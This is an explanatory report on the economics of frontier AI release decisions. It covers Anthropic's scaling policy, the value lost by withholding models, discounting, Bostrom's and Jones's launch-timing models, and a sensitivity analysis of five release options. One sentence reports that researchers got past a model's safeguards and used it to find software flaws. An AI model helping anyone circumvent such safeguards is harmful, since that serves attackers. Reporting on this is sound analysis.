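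On balance, Williams and Freund still prefer the new version. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think the old exception would have tempted it to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. But they say a pause could have shown other people that the danger was serious and prompted them to act. This is another indirect effect, and it counts in favour of pausing unilaterally.

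Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, sets extra requirements for marginal arguments. They apply when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. It must then explain in its risk report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
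- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

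Reporting absolute risk alongside marginal risk partly answers the objection about small shares. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the risk if all AI developers had models and practices like its own. With three identical models, a company would have to report an absolute risk of 0.271 as well as a marginal risk of 0.081. If any one model is enough to cause the harm, it would have to report an absolute risk of 1 as well as a marginal risk of 0.

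But Anthropic decides for itself whether the absolute risk is high, and if it decides that it isn't, none of the extra requirements apply. A company that wants to avoid these requirements therefore has a reason to underrate the absolute risk, much as the old exception gave it a reason to underrate its marginal risk. The February report rated all four threats it covered "low" or "very low". It rated the risk from AI that automates research and development "very low", and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating. thezvi notes that in August Anthropic revised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low".

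Anthropic also makes some promises, which depend on what competitors do, about models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their safeguards, even if that requires a delay.

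If several developers made the second promise and could check on one another, each could be careful without fearing that the rest would race ahead. But the promise doesn't apply if even one competitor falls short, or if Anthropic can't tell whether any has. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether either promise applies.

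## What is lost by holding a model back

When a developer holds a model back, the people who would have used it carry on with something else. The forgone benefit is the extra value they would have got from the new model over the next-best one available, for as long as that advantage would have lasted:

F = Σₜ Nₜ × (vₜ − bₜ)

Nₜ is the number of people who would have used the new model in month t. vₜ is what that month's use would have been worth to each of them, minus the cost of running the model, and bₜ is the same figure for the next-best model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people would value the new model at $50 a month and the next-best at $47, and that a rival catches up after five months. The forgone benefit is $3 a month for each of those people over five months, or $1.5 billion in total. Counting the full $50 for a whole year would overstate it as $60 billion.

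A model's lead over its competitors tends to be short. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked the use of several hundred models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between companies' models. The most-used model usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had held just 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier.

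### Postponed or lost for good

Some of a model's benefits can be delayed without being lost. A company that wants to tidy up old software can do it in December instead of June, and the loss from waiting depends mostly on the discount rate. But a patient who dies in August after a missed diagnosis gains nothing from a better model in December. A new treatment combines the two cases, because if a delay puts off its discovery by a year, the people who needed it during that year miss out permanently, while later patients are unaffected.

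Competition can also make some of the loss from a delay permanent. If rivals will match a model in eight months whatever its developer does, a six-month delay cuts the time that users have a better model than rivals offer from eight months to two. A regulator that delayed every developer by six months would cause a larger loss, because the next-best models would be late too.

The June 2026 ban took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Fable's users lost access for 19 days. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Mythos came back only for selected American organisations that the government had approved. Its other users had no date for its return.

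### What people would accept to go without AI

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so economists can't use prices to tell how much people value them. Instead, they try to measure consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to plot a demand curve, and the area under it is the average compensation people would need.

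| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the average multiplied by the number of users and by twelve. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

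These totals are rough. People answering a survey may not choose as they would if they really had to give up the tools. About 12% refused even $500, and counting them as if they had accepted it makes the total too low. The average is more than ten times the median, so a minority of users account for most of the value.

An analyst can't assign a share of this total to one model, because the survey asked people to give up every AI tool at once. Someone who loses only ChatGPT can open Gemini. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and they suspect the average user can easily swap one tool for another. Suppose a model has 20% of American users. Its share of the $172 billion would be $34 billion, but if those users could get 95% of the value from the next-best model, they would lose only $1.7 billion if it were withdrawn.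 Splitting the total by market share makes the same mistake as using Shapley shares of risk in a release decision.

### What a better model adds at work

Productivity studies show a similar gap between the value of having AI and the value of having a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or no AI. Those with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished paid tasks faster. But each year of model progress cut the time per task by only 8%, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. The participants used a plain chat window with few tools, so the study may understate what newer models add when they can work on their own.

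A release decision needs a figure like the 8%. Experiments that compare AI with no AI are also becoming harder to run. When METR (2026) repeated its trial with experienced programmers, it estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for returning participants and 4% for new recruits, though both ranges included no effect. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial probably missed much of the benefit. Surveys tend to overstate the benefit. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work, but METR's staff, who know how often people overestimate this, gave the lowest answers of any group.

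The suspension of Fable 5 allowed a direct comparison with the next-best model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable during the three days before the suspension. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that were accepted within a week. The control group was 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Access to Fable raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

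This is weak evidence that Fable was no more useful. The programmers were getting 93% of their pull requests accepted before Fable came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the changes were accepted by the same programmers who submitted them. The measure also misses any time the programmers saved. Still, their later use of Fable suggests that many could manage without it, since it accounted for 82% of their pull requests in its first three days but only 27% in the two weeks after it came back.

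Hua also looked at programmers who switched to newer models at six other releases. They got 2.4% more pull requests accepted per week than those who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Suppose the world spends $1 trillion a year on programmers' pay, output is worth what programmers are paid, and all of them upgrade. A 2.4% gain would then be worth $24 billion a year, and the interval would run from a loss of $49 billion to a gain of $102 billion. An effect too small for this study to detect could still matter a lot to a release decision.

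A new kind of tool may add more than a new model. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, who already had older AI tools. Those who adopted agents that can run commands on their computers completed about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that completing more pull requests isn't the same as delivering more value.

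### Health and security

For health, the analyst needs the number of deaths or illnesses that the new model would prevent and the next-best model wouldn't. The best evidence would be a trial in which some doctors or patients use the new model and others use the existing one. If the new model prevented 100 more deaths a year, the gain would be $1 billion a year at $10 million per life. The analyst shouldn't add the full consumer surplus to this, because people who use a chatbot for medical advice may already have included their health in the compensation they asked for.

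The number of software flaws a model finds is a poor measure of its security benefit, because attackers would never have used most of them and another model might have found the rest soon afterwards. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws that the next-best model would miss, attackers would have used 2% of them before anyone else fixed them, and each attack would have cost $10 million. The benefit is then $200 million. This figure depends on how much of a head start defenders get, since attackers can also use the model to find flaws. AP reports that the government's worries about Fable began when Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and used it to find flaws.

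If better defences also make a catastrophe less likely, that gain belongs in the catastrophe probability. Counting it again as a benefit would make release look better than it is.

### Why revenue is a poor guide

A developer knows its revenue far better than its users' surplus, but revenue measures something different. When a customer pays $20, the developer gains what the customer loses, so the price drops out of the social total. What remains is the change in value after running costs. These invented monthly figures show how far the two can diverge:

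| Customer | Value of new model after running costs | Value of next-best after running costs | Developer's revenue | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches from an equally good rival | $45 | $45 | $20 | $0 |
| Gets better results than before | $60 | $50 | $20 | $10 |
| Uses it free and had no alternative | $8 | $0 | $0 | $8 |

Across the whole market, users seem to gain much more than companies earn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion surplus in the United States with the roughly $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on these tools in 2025. They also cite economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 3% of the social gains from major technologies in the late twentieth century. But an analyst can't estimate one model's benefit by multiplying its revenue by thirty, because its sales may have moved from another model.

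Economists measure such movement with a diversion ratio, the share of a product's lost customers who go to a particular alternative. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked for signs of this movement on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell and use of rivals' models hardly changed. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the similar models Fradkin examined lost much use, which suggests that Google had attracted new demand. If the two new models had earned the same revenue, Google would therefore probably have gained more, because some of Anthropic's revenue would have replaced what its older model was already earning.

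Open weights create the opposite problem, since the developer may earn nothing from people who run the model themselves. MIT Sloan reports an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that customers could save about $25 billion a year by moving from closed models to cheaper open ones. But part of that saving would be a transfer from closed developers' profits, and customers could already save this money by switching to existing open models. The estimated benefit of a new open model should include only lower running costs and uses that existing models don't allow.

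### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes three kinds of benefits: directing AI towards especially useful work such as science and health care, making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and informing the public and governments about AI. Anthropic tries to count only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, which is the right comparison.

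But these are mostly benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company, as the section's title indicates. An analyst can learn little from them about what society would lose if the company held back Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Suppose Anthropic's place at the frontier is worth $50 billion to society, and holding back one model lowers its chance of keeping that place by 2 percentage points. The analyst should credit the release with 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. If the company credited every release with the full $50 billion, it could justify almost any of them.

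The section also doesn't estimate the value of any benefit. Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days, but neither figure measures how much the nonprofits or scientists gained. If each scientist gained $1,000 a month over what other tools offered, the connectors would be worth $120 million a year, but the report gives no basis for choosing $1,000 over $10.

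Anthropic concludes that its development and release of AI so far pass a "societal cost-benefit test". It bases this mainly on its judgement that the risks are low, and says it may have to rely more on its account of the benefits if the risks rise. It also acknowledges that it may be speeding up other developers, and that it isn't obvious whether this is good or bad overall.

### Small gains and speculative cures

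Benefits that are spread thinly are easy to leave out. If 100 million people each gain $5 a month, the total is $6 billion a year, but none of them would notice the loss enough to complain when a developer or regulator delays the model. Reviewers who ask for named beneficiaries will miss nearly all of this benefit.

Enthusiasts often make the opposite error and overstate the value of cures. Imagine a developer that says its model could cure a disease that kills a million people a year. At $10 million per life, having the cure a year earlier is worth $10 trillion. But suppose the model has only a 1% chance of leading to a treatment a year before researchers using the next-best model would find it. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so the chance of both finding the treatment and getting it to patients is about 0.1%. The expected value is about $10 billion, and patients would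 probably have to wait many years for the treatment.

Both the cure and an engineered virus depend on a chain of uncertain steps. The analyst should multiply the probabilities of the steps in each chain and compare each result with what would happen without the new model. Some people instead count the full $10 trillion because nobody has ruled out the cure, but ignore engineered viruses because nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic. Others take every imagined disaster seriously but dismiss any benefit that lacks a clinical trial.

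### Benefits of the five options

For the invented developer, the analyst uses these benefits over the coming year, measured against the next-best model:

| Option | Benefit in one year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | $0 | Nobody uses the model |
| Internal only | $2 billion | Staff do better research and improve the developer's other products |
| Partners first | $14 billion | $4 billion in the first half-year and $10 billion in the second |
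| General access now | $20 billion | $10 billion in each half-year |
| Open weights now | $30 billion | Adds cheaper use, and uses that require people to adapt the model or run it themselves |

Although there are few partners, they get 40% of the value of general access in the first half-year because the developer chooses organisations that can do the most with the model. Starting with partners therefore gives up $6 billion compared with immediate general access, and keeping the model internal gives up $18 billion.

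The even split between half-years assumes the model's advantage lasts all year. If rivals catch up quickly and $15 billion of the $20 billion comes in the first half, starting with partners would produce only $11 billion and forgo $9 billion.

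## Comparing benefits now with catastrophe later

All the invented developer's benefits and risks fall within one year, so its analyst can add them up without asking when each one arrives. Longer analyses need a way to compare dates. People may run published weights for a decade, and a drug that a model helps to discover may take as long to reach patients. Economists convert later gains and losses into a present value:

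PV = B / (1 + r)ᵗ

B is the inflation-adjusted net benefit t years from now, and r is the annual discount rate. At a rate of 3.5%, a $10 trillion catastrophe 30 years from now counts as a loss of $3.6 trillion today.

### Three reasons to count the future for less

Many governments build their discount rate from a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg + L

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. If δ is 0.5%, a death 30 years from now counts for 14% less than a death today. Some economists think δ should be zero.

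The second term accounts for growing wealth. Consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and μ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When μ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If our grandchildren will be richer than we are, a dollar does more good now than it will for them.

L allows for the chance that nobody will be there to benefit, or that a disaster will have wiped out the benefit. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British government spending decisions, sets δ at 0.5%, μ at 1, g at 2% and L at 1%, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%.

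The wealth term applies to money but not to lives, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. HM Treasury therefore drops the term for health effects and discounts them at 1.5%. An analyst who has already valued lives in dollars can get nearly the same result by letting that value rise with incomes. If the $10 million value of a statistical life grows by 2% a year, it reaches $18.1 million in 30 years, which is worth $6.5 million today when discounted at 3.5%. A constant $10 million discounted at 1.5% comes to $6.4 million. But discounting a constant $10 million at 3.5% gives only $3.6 million, which greatly undervalues lives lost later.

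### Official rates in late 2026

Britain has cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). The cut followed an independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, in which Freeman and Groom (2026) lowered expected growth to 1.5% and raised μ to 1.25. They also subtracted half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, because money put aside for hard times is especially valuable. This gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5, or about 1.9%. They settled on 2% after looking at bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, then added one percentage point because most public projects deliver less when the economy does badly.

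Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 1.5% for projects, such as pandemic preparedness, that pay off mainly in disasters. Much spending on AI safety seems to fit that description.

The American position is less settled. In 2003, the White House budget office told agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7% in Circular A-4, its guidance on regulation. The 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a rate of 2% that falls to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. President Trump later ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that experts raised a legal objection under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act.

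| Rate | Where it comes from | Present value of a $10 trillion loss in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | US, 2003 version | $1.3 trillion |
| 3.5% | Britain, before the cut | $3.6 trillion |
| 3% | Britain now; US, 2003 version | $4.1 trillion |
| 2% | US, 2023 version | $5.5 trillion |
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom's rate for protection against disasters | $6.4 trillion |

An agency that uses a 7% discount rate gives the catastrophe less than a quarter of the weight it would get at 2%. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on any standard rate for projects large enough to change the whole economy's growth. They recommend modeling people's welfare directly instead.

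### Counting each hazard once

The L term can count the same risk twice in a decision model that already contains a probability of catastrophe. Suppose an analyst thinks humanity has a 1% chance of extinction each year, and multiplies every benefit by the probability that people survive to enjoy it. A benefit ten years away then loses about 10% of its value. If the discount rate also includes 1% for extinction, the benefit loses about 18%.

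Including the hazard in the discount rate, r, also prevents the analyst from showing how the hazard differs between options. Release may raise it and safety work may lower it, but the analyst applies the same r to every option. Freeman and Groom point out that the Treasury's L mixed extinction, individual deaths and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They want the discount rate to reflect only how far away a benefit is and how closely it follows the economy.

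The discount rate shouldn't include the catastrophe in the running example, because that catastrophe leaves almost everyone alive to benefit from whatever the developer does.

### When to stop waiting

Once the hazards are separate from the discount rate, an analyst can ask how long a risky launch should wait. The simplest case is a superintelligence whose launch either goes well or kills everyone. While people wait, they face a background hazard h, the yearly probability of dying from something else. A person survives a wait of T years with probability e⁻ʰᵀ. Meanwhile safety work cuts the launch risk p at a proportional rate s, so that p = p₀e⁻ˢᵀ. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is:

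e⁻ʰᵀ × (1 − p)

Waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk at the rate sp. It also costs h(1 − p), because some people who would have survived the launch die before it happens. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

sp = h(1 − p), which gives p = h / (h + s)

A hazard of 2.5% a year corresponds to 40 more years of life on average. If s is 20%, the stopping risk is 0.025 / 0.225, or 11.1%. A starting risk of 30% takes about five years to fall to that level, and waiting raises the overall chance of survival from 70% to about 79%. A starting risk of 5% is already below the stopping risk, so the rule implies launching at once.

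People of different ages would want different launch dates. Someone with 10 years left to live has a hazard of about 10% and a stopping risk of 33%, so they would accept a 30% launch risk today. Someone with 60 years left would wait nearly seven years.

This rule leaves out the value of life before the launch, so five good years followed by a fatal launch score the same as death today. It also leaves out the length and quality of life afterwards, and the option of not launching.

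### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom fills most of these gaps by counting expected years of life, both before and after the launch. His 97% limit for launching now rather than never is one case of a general condition on the launch risk x:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The 33% limit for a launch that adds only 20 years would rise to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

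These limits are high partly because never launching is a poor alternative. Someone who can wait for a safer launch should accept much less. In Bostrom's model without discounting, the stopping risk becomes (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s). With s at 20%, that is 10.8%, hardly different from the simple rule's 11.1%, because the years before launch are few beside the 1,400 that might follow. His formula gives these delays:

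| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. When it hardly improves, waiting gains little and people keep dying, so an early launch is better unless the starting risk is very high. Most cases where a long delay is best fall between these extremes.

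Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after they have a system capable of superintelligence but haven't deployed it, rather than at a steady rate, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the world became more dangerous during the pause and death rates doubled, the pause should be somewhat shorter.

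Discounting can push the launch date either way. With a starting risk of 30% and s at 20%, Bostrom's formulas give:

| Life after a successful launch | Delay with no discounting | Delay at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| As good as before | 5.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Twice as good | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
| Ten times as good | 5.0 years | 1.9 years |

In the first row, the launch only makes lives longer, and most of the extra years are decades or centuries away. Discounting greatly reduces the value of those years but barely reduces the loss from dying in a failed launch, so discounting favours caution. In the other rows, a successful launch also improves life in the years soon after it. Delay postpones that improvement, which matters more to an impatient person.

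### Jones and the value of getting richer

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by economist Charles Jones (2023), starts with a model in which the benefit of advanced AI is higher consumption, not longer lives. Each year that people use the AI, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% risk of extinction. In this model, people should stop using it when a year of life is worth 10% / 1% = 10 times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth roughly $250,000, about six times a year's consumption of roughly $40,000.

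As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises from six towards ten. How fast it rises depends on μ, the same quantity as in the Ramsey formula:

| μ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13.5 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
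| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Jones reports the results for 1, 2 and 3. The other two rows use his formula with the value Freeman and Groom chose for Britain and the top of the range they found plausible. Differences within that range have only a modest effect on the evaluation of a road or a hospital, but they reduce the acceptable risk of extinction from a third to a twelfth. Doubling the yearly risk to 2% has an even larger effect, because the target ratio drops to five. A year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption, so people should never start.

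Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, after which the benefits last. If μ is above 1, consumption can only improve a life up to a ceiling, so extra riches soon stop mattering. With μ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for permanent growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for immediate infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer life isn't subject to the ceiling, and Jones notes that it comes "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

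This explains most of the gap between Jones's 4.9% and Bostrom's 97%. Jones at most doubles life expectancy, while Bostrom multiplies the remaining years by 35. Bostrom also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as life gets longer, but in the health studies he uses, extra years lose value much more slowly than extra money does. With his middle value for this effect, and treating both lifespans as certain, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, so the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe for launching now rather than never falls only to 93%. The acceptable risk therefore depends mainly on whether superintelligence would make people live far longer or mostly make them richer.

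### Testing the assumptions

These results depend heavily on the assumption that AI ends ageing. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the stopping risk would fall from 10.8% to 3.7%, and the wait from a starting risk of 30% would double to more than ten years. Bostrom replies that 1,400 years is conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. That may be true, but nobody has yet stopped a person from ageing.

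The objection that new treatments would take years to test and distribute is weaker. If they took ten years, people would wait the same ten years after launch, whenever it happened, and the stopping risk would stay close to 11%.

A constant hazard of 2.5% a year also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It implies that 200 million of the 8 billion people alive today will die next year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%, because most people are decades away from a high risk of death. Putting 0.8% into the simple rule lowers the stopping risk to about 4% and lengthens the five-year wait to about ten years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter than ten years, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

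Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and the delays grow if future generations count too. Individual deaths then matter much less than threats to humanity as a whole, so h should be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. At 0.1% a year, the stopping risk is 0.5% and the wait from a starting risk of 30% is about 20 years. A higher extinction risk during the wait, for example from the spread of engineered viruses and autonomous weapons, would favor launching sooner. But even at 1% a year, the stopping risk is 4.8% and the wait is nine years.

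The models described so far also assume that safety progress happens automatically over time. A starting risk of 30% justifies a five-year wait if s = 20%, but no wait if s = 5%, because the stopping risk is then 33%. So a developer can't defend a delay without saying who will do the safety work and with what resources.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that safety progress requires computing power, which a developer could otherwise use to serve customers or improve its models' capabilities. Gan separates the danger of each month spent at a given level of capability from the danger of each step up to a higher one. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each step, but it also adds months of exposure to the first danger.

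In one of Gan's scenarios, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts this to 51% without delaying any new capability. Gan chose the starting probability for illustration, but the result shows that delaying a launch isn't the only way to reduce the risk.

Rivals also limit how long a developer can delay. Gan caps the delay at 12 months, and Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months. A developer acting alone can't delay for five or ten years, because someone else would launch first. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers, or let chips and algorithms accumulate so that later progress is more sudden. For such reasons, he doesn't treat his optimal dates as policy recommendations.

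### One model among many

None of these delays applies to the invented developer's model. Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence as a single event that settles whether everyone dies soon or lives for centuries. Releasing an ordinary frontier model is not a one-time event and does not settle that question. People will go on ageing whether or not the developer releases it, so the 2.5% hazard is not a harm caused by delay. A better model will probably replace it within months, and a delay deprives users only of its advantage over the next-best model during that time. A catastrophe that kills a million people also leaves others to make later decisions, including those about the model's successors.

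The discount rate and μ matter little on this scale. Delaying $10 billion of benefits by six months costs about $150 million at 3% a year, while starting with partners gives up $6 billion. $20 billion spread evenly over the world's population is $2.50 each, far too little to change what an extra dollar is worth to anyone.

The timing rule's main comparison still works. Waiting another month is worthwhile if that month's work reduces expected harm by more than users lose in benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a one-off risk with $5 billion in expected harm, each month of safety work removes 30% of the remaining risk, and users lose $1 billion in benefits for every month they wait. The first month removes $1.5 billion of expected harm and the second removes $1.05 billion. The third would remove only about $0.7 billion, so the developer should release the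 model after two months.

A developer might still argue that each release brings superintelligence closer, and that with 170,000 people dying every day, getting there even one day sooner outweighs the other benefits. On Bostrom's assumptions, whether launching sooner saves lives overall depends on the launch risk. If that risk is 30% and falling by a fifth each year, launching a day earlier would save about 120,000 people who would otherwise have died just before a successful launch, but losing a day of safety work would add about 1.3 million expected deaths. The developer would need to know how risky the eventual launch will be and how far one release moves its date before counting the earlier launch as a benefit.

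## Working the model through and finding what changes the answer

The hypothetical developer's analyst can now rank the five options by net value, which is an option's benefit minus its expected loss. The expected loss is the option's added chance of catastrophe multiplied by the $10 trillion loss. Sealing the model is the baseline, so its net value is zero.

| Option | Benefit | Added chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Net value | Benefit ÷ expected loss |
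|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | – |
| Internal only | $2 billion | 0.01 points | $1 billion | $1 billion | 2 |
| Partners first | $14 billion | 0.02 points | $2 billion | $12 billion | 7 |
| General access now | $20 billion | 0.05 points | $5 billion | $15 billion | 4 |
| Open weights now | $30 billion | 0.40 points | $40 billion | −$10 billion | 0.75 |

General access has the highest net value, $3 billion more than releasing to partners first. It brings $6 billion more benefit and $3 billion more expected loss. Releasing open weights instead of general access would add $10 billion of benefit but $35 billion of expected loss.

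Anyone who ranked the options by the ratio in the last column would choose partners first and give up $3 billion. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* found that British decision-makers put too much emphasis on ratios like this. *The Green Book (2026)*, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials not to judge a project by whether its ratio passes a threshold. The ratio is still useful for showing the factor by which the analyst could have underestimated an option's expected loss before sealing the model would be better.

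### How wrong the risk estimates can be

The estimated losses could easily be several times too high or too low. To test how much this matters, let k be the factor by which true expected losses exceed the estimates, so that k = 1 means the estimates are right. An option with benefit B and estimated loss L then has a net value of B − kL. Two options are equally good when:

k = (B₁ − B₂) / (L₁ − L₂)

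This gives three break-even values that matter:

- open weights and general access: (30 − 20) / (40 − 5) ≈ 0.29
- general access and partners first: (20 − 14) / (5 − 2) = 2
- partners first and sealed: (14 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 7

The next table gives net values in billions of dollars for one k in each range.

| k | Sealed | Internal only | Partners first | General access | Open weights | Best option |
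|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 13.6 | 19 | 22 | Open weights (below 0.29) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 15 | −10 | General access (0.29 to 2) |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 6 | 0 | −130 | Partners first (2 to 7) |
| 10 | 0 | −8 | −6 | −30 | −370 | Sealed (above 7) |

Internal use is never best, because partners first beats it whenever k is below 12 and sealing beats it whenever k is above 2. No single option beats it at every k, so an analyst couldn't have removed it earlier by checking for dominance.

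HM Treasury calls break-even values "switching values" and tells officials to calculate them for at least their preferred option. People can also use them to settle arguments. Someone who thinks k is 0.5 and someone who thinks it is 1.8 disagree by a factor of nearly four about the danger, but both should choose general access because both estimates are below the switching value of 2. If a third person thinks k is 3, the three only need to find out whether k is above or below 2.

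### Errors in the loss and errors in the probability

The expected loss is a product of three numbers. For general access:

0.0005 × 1,000,000 deaths × $10 million = $5 billion

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so k = 2 could mean that general access adds 0.10 points of risk, that a catastrophe kills two million people, or that preventing a death is worth $20 million. Three modest underestimates are also enough to erase general access's lead, because raising all three numbers by 26% roughly doubles the result (1.26³ ≈ 2).

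*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a similar result for how much evidence of safety a developer should require before deploying a model. The amount depends on how many times worse an unsafe deployment is than an unnecessary delay, multiplied by the prior odds that the model is unsafe, so doubling either one raises the required strength of evidence by the same amount.

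A single k works only for errors that affect every option in the same proportion. A wrong value per death does this, but a wrong estimate of how often attackers get past the filters changes the misuse risk without changing the 0.01 points from internal use. If the misuse risk were more than 12 times the estimate and the internal risk were right, internal use would become the best option.

The benefits are uncertain too. If they are all half as large as estimated, the three break-even values also halve, to 0.14, 1 and 3.5. General access then ties with partners first at $5 billion, even if the risk estimates are exactly right.

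### Changing one input at a time

In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input and holds the others at their best guesses. The table tests the $3 billion lead of general access over partners first in this way, using invented values less favourable to general access. The misuse risk under partners first stays at a quarter of the risk under general access.

| Input | Best guess | Less favourable value | Lead at that value | Lead disappears at |
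|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a catastrophe | $10 trillion | $15 trillion | $1.5 billion | $20 trillion |
| Misuse risk under general access | 0.04 points | 0.06 points | $1.5 billion | 0.08 points |
| Share of the year's benefit that comes in the first half | 50% | 40% | $1.8 billion | 25% |
| Share of first-half benefit that partners alone would get | 40% | 50% | $2 billion | 70% |

General access remains the better option in every row. The table omits the risk from internal use because that risk is the same under both options, so a better estimate of it couldn't change this choice. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes the aim as a "requisite" model, one with just enough in it to resolve the problem.

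Gan tested the model of computing power and safety research by varying four assumptions separately. One was the probability of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan lowered from 75% to as little as 5%. Moving computing power to safety research early still beat moving it at a constant rate, by 0.53 to 8.54 percentage points.

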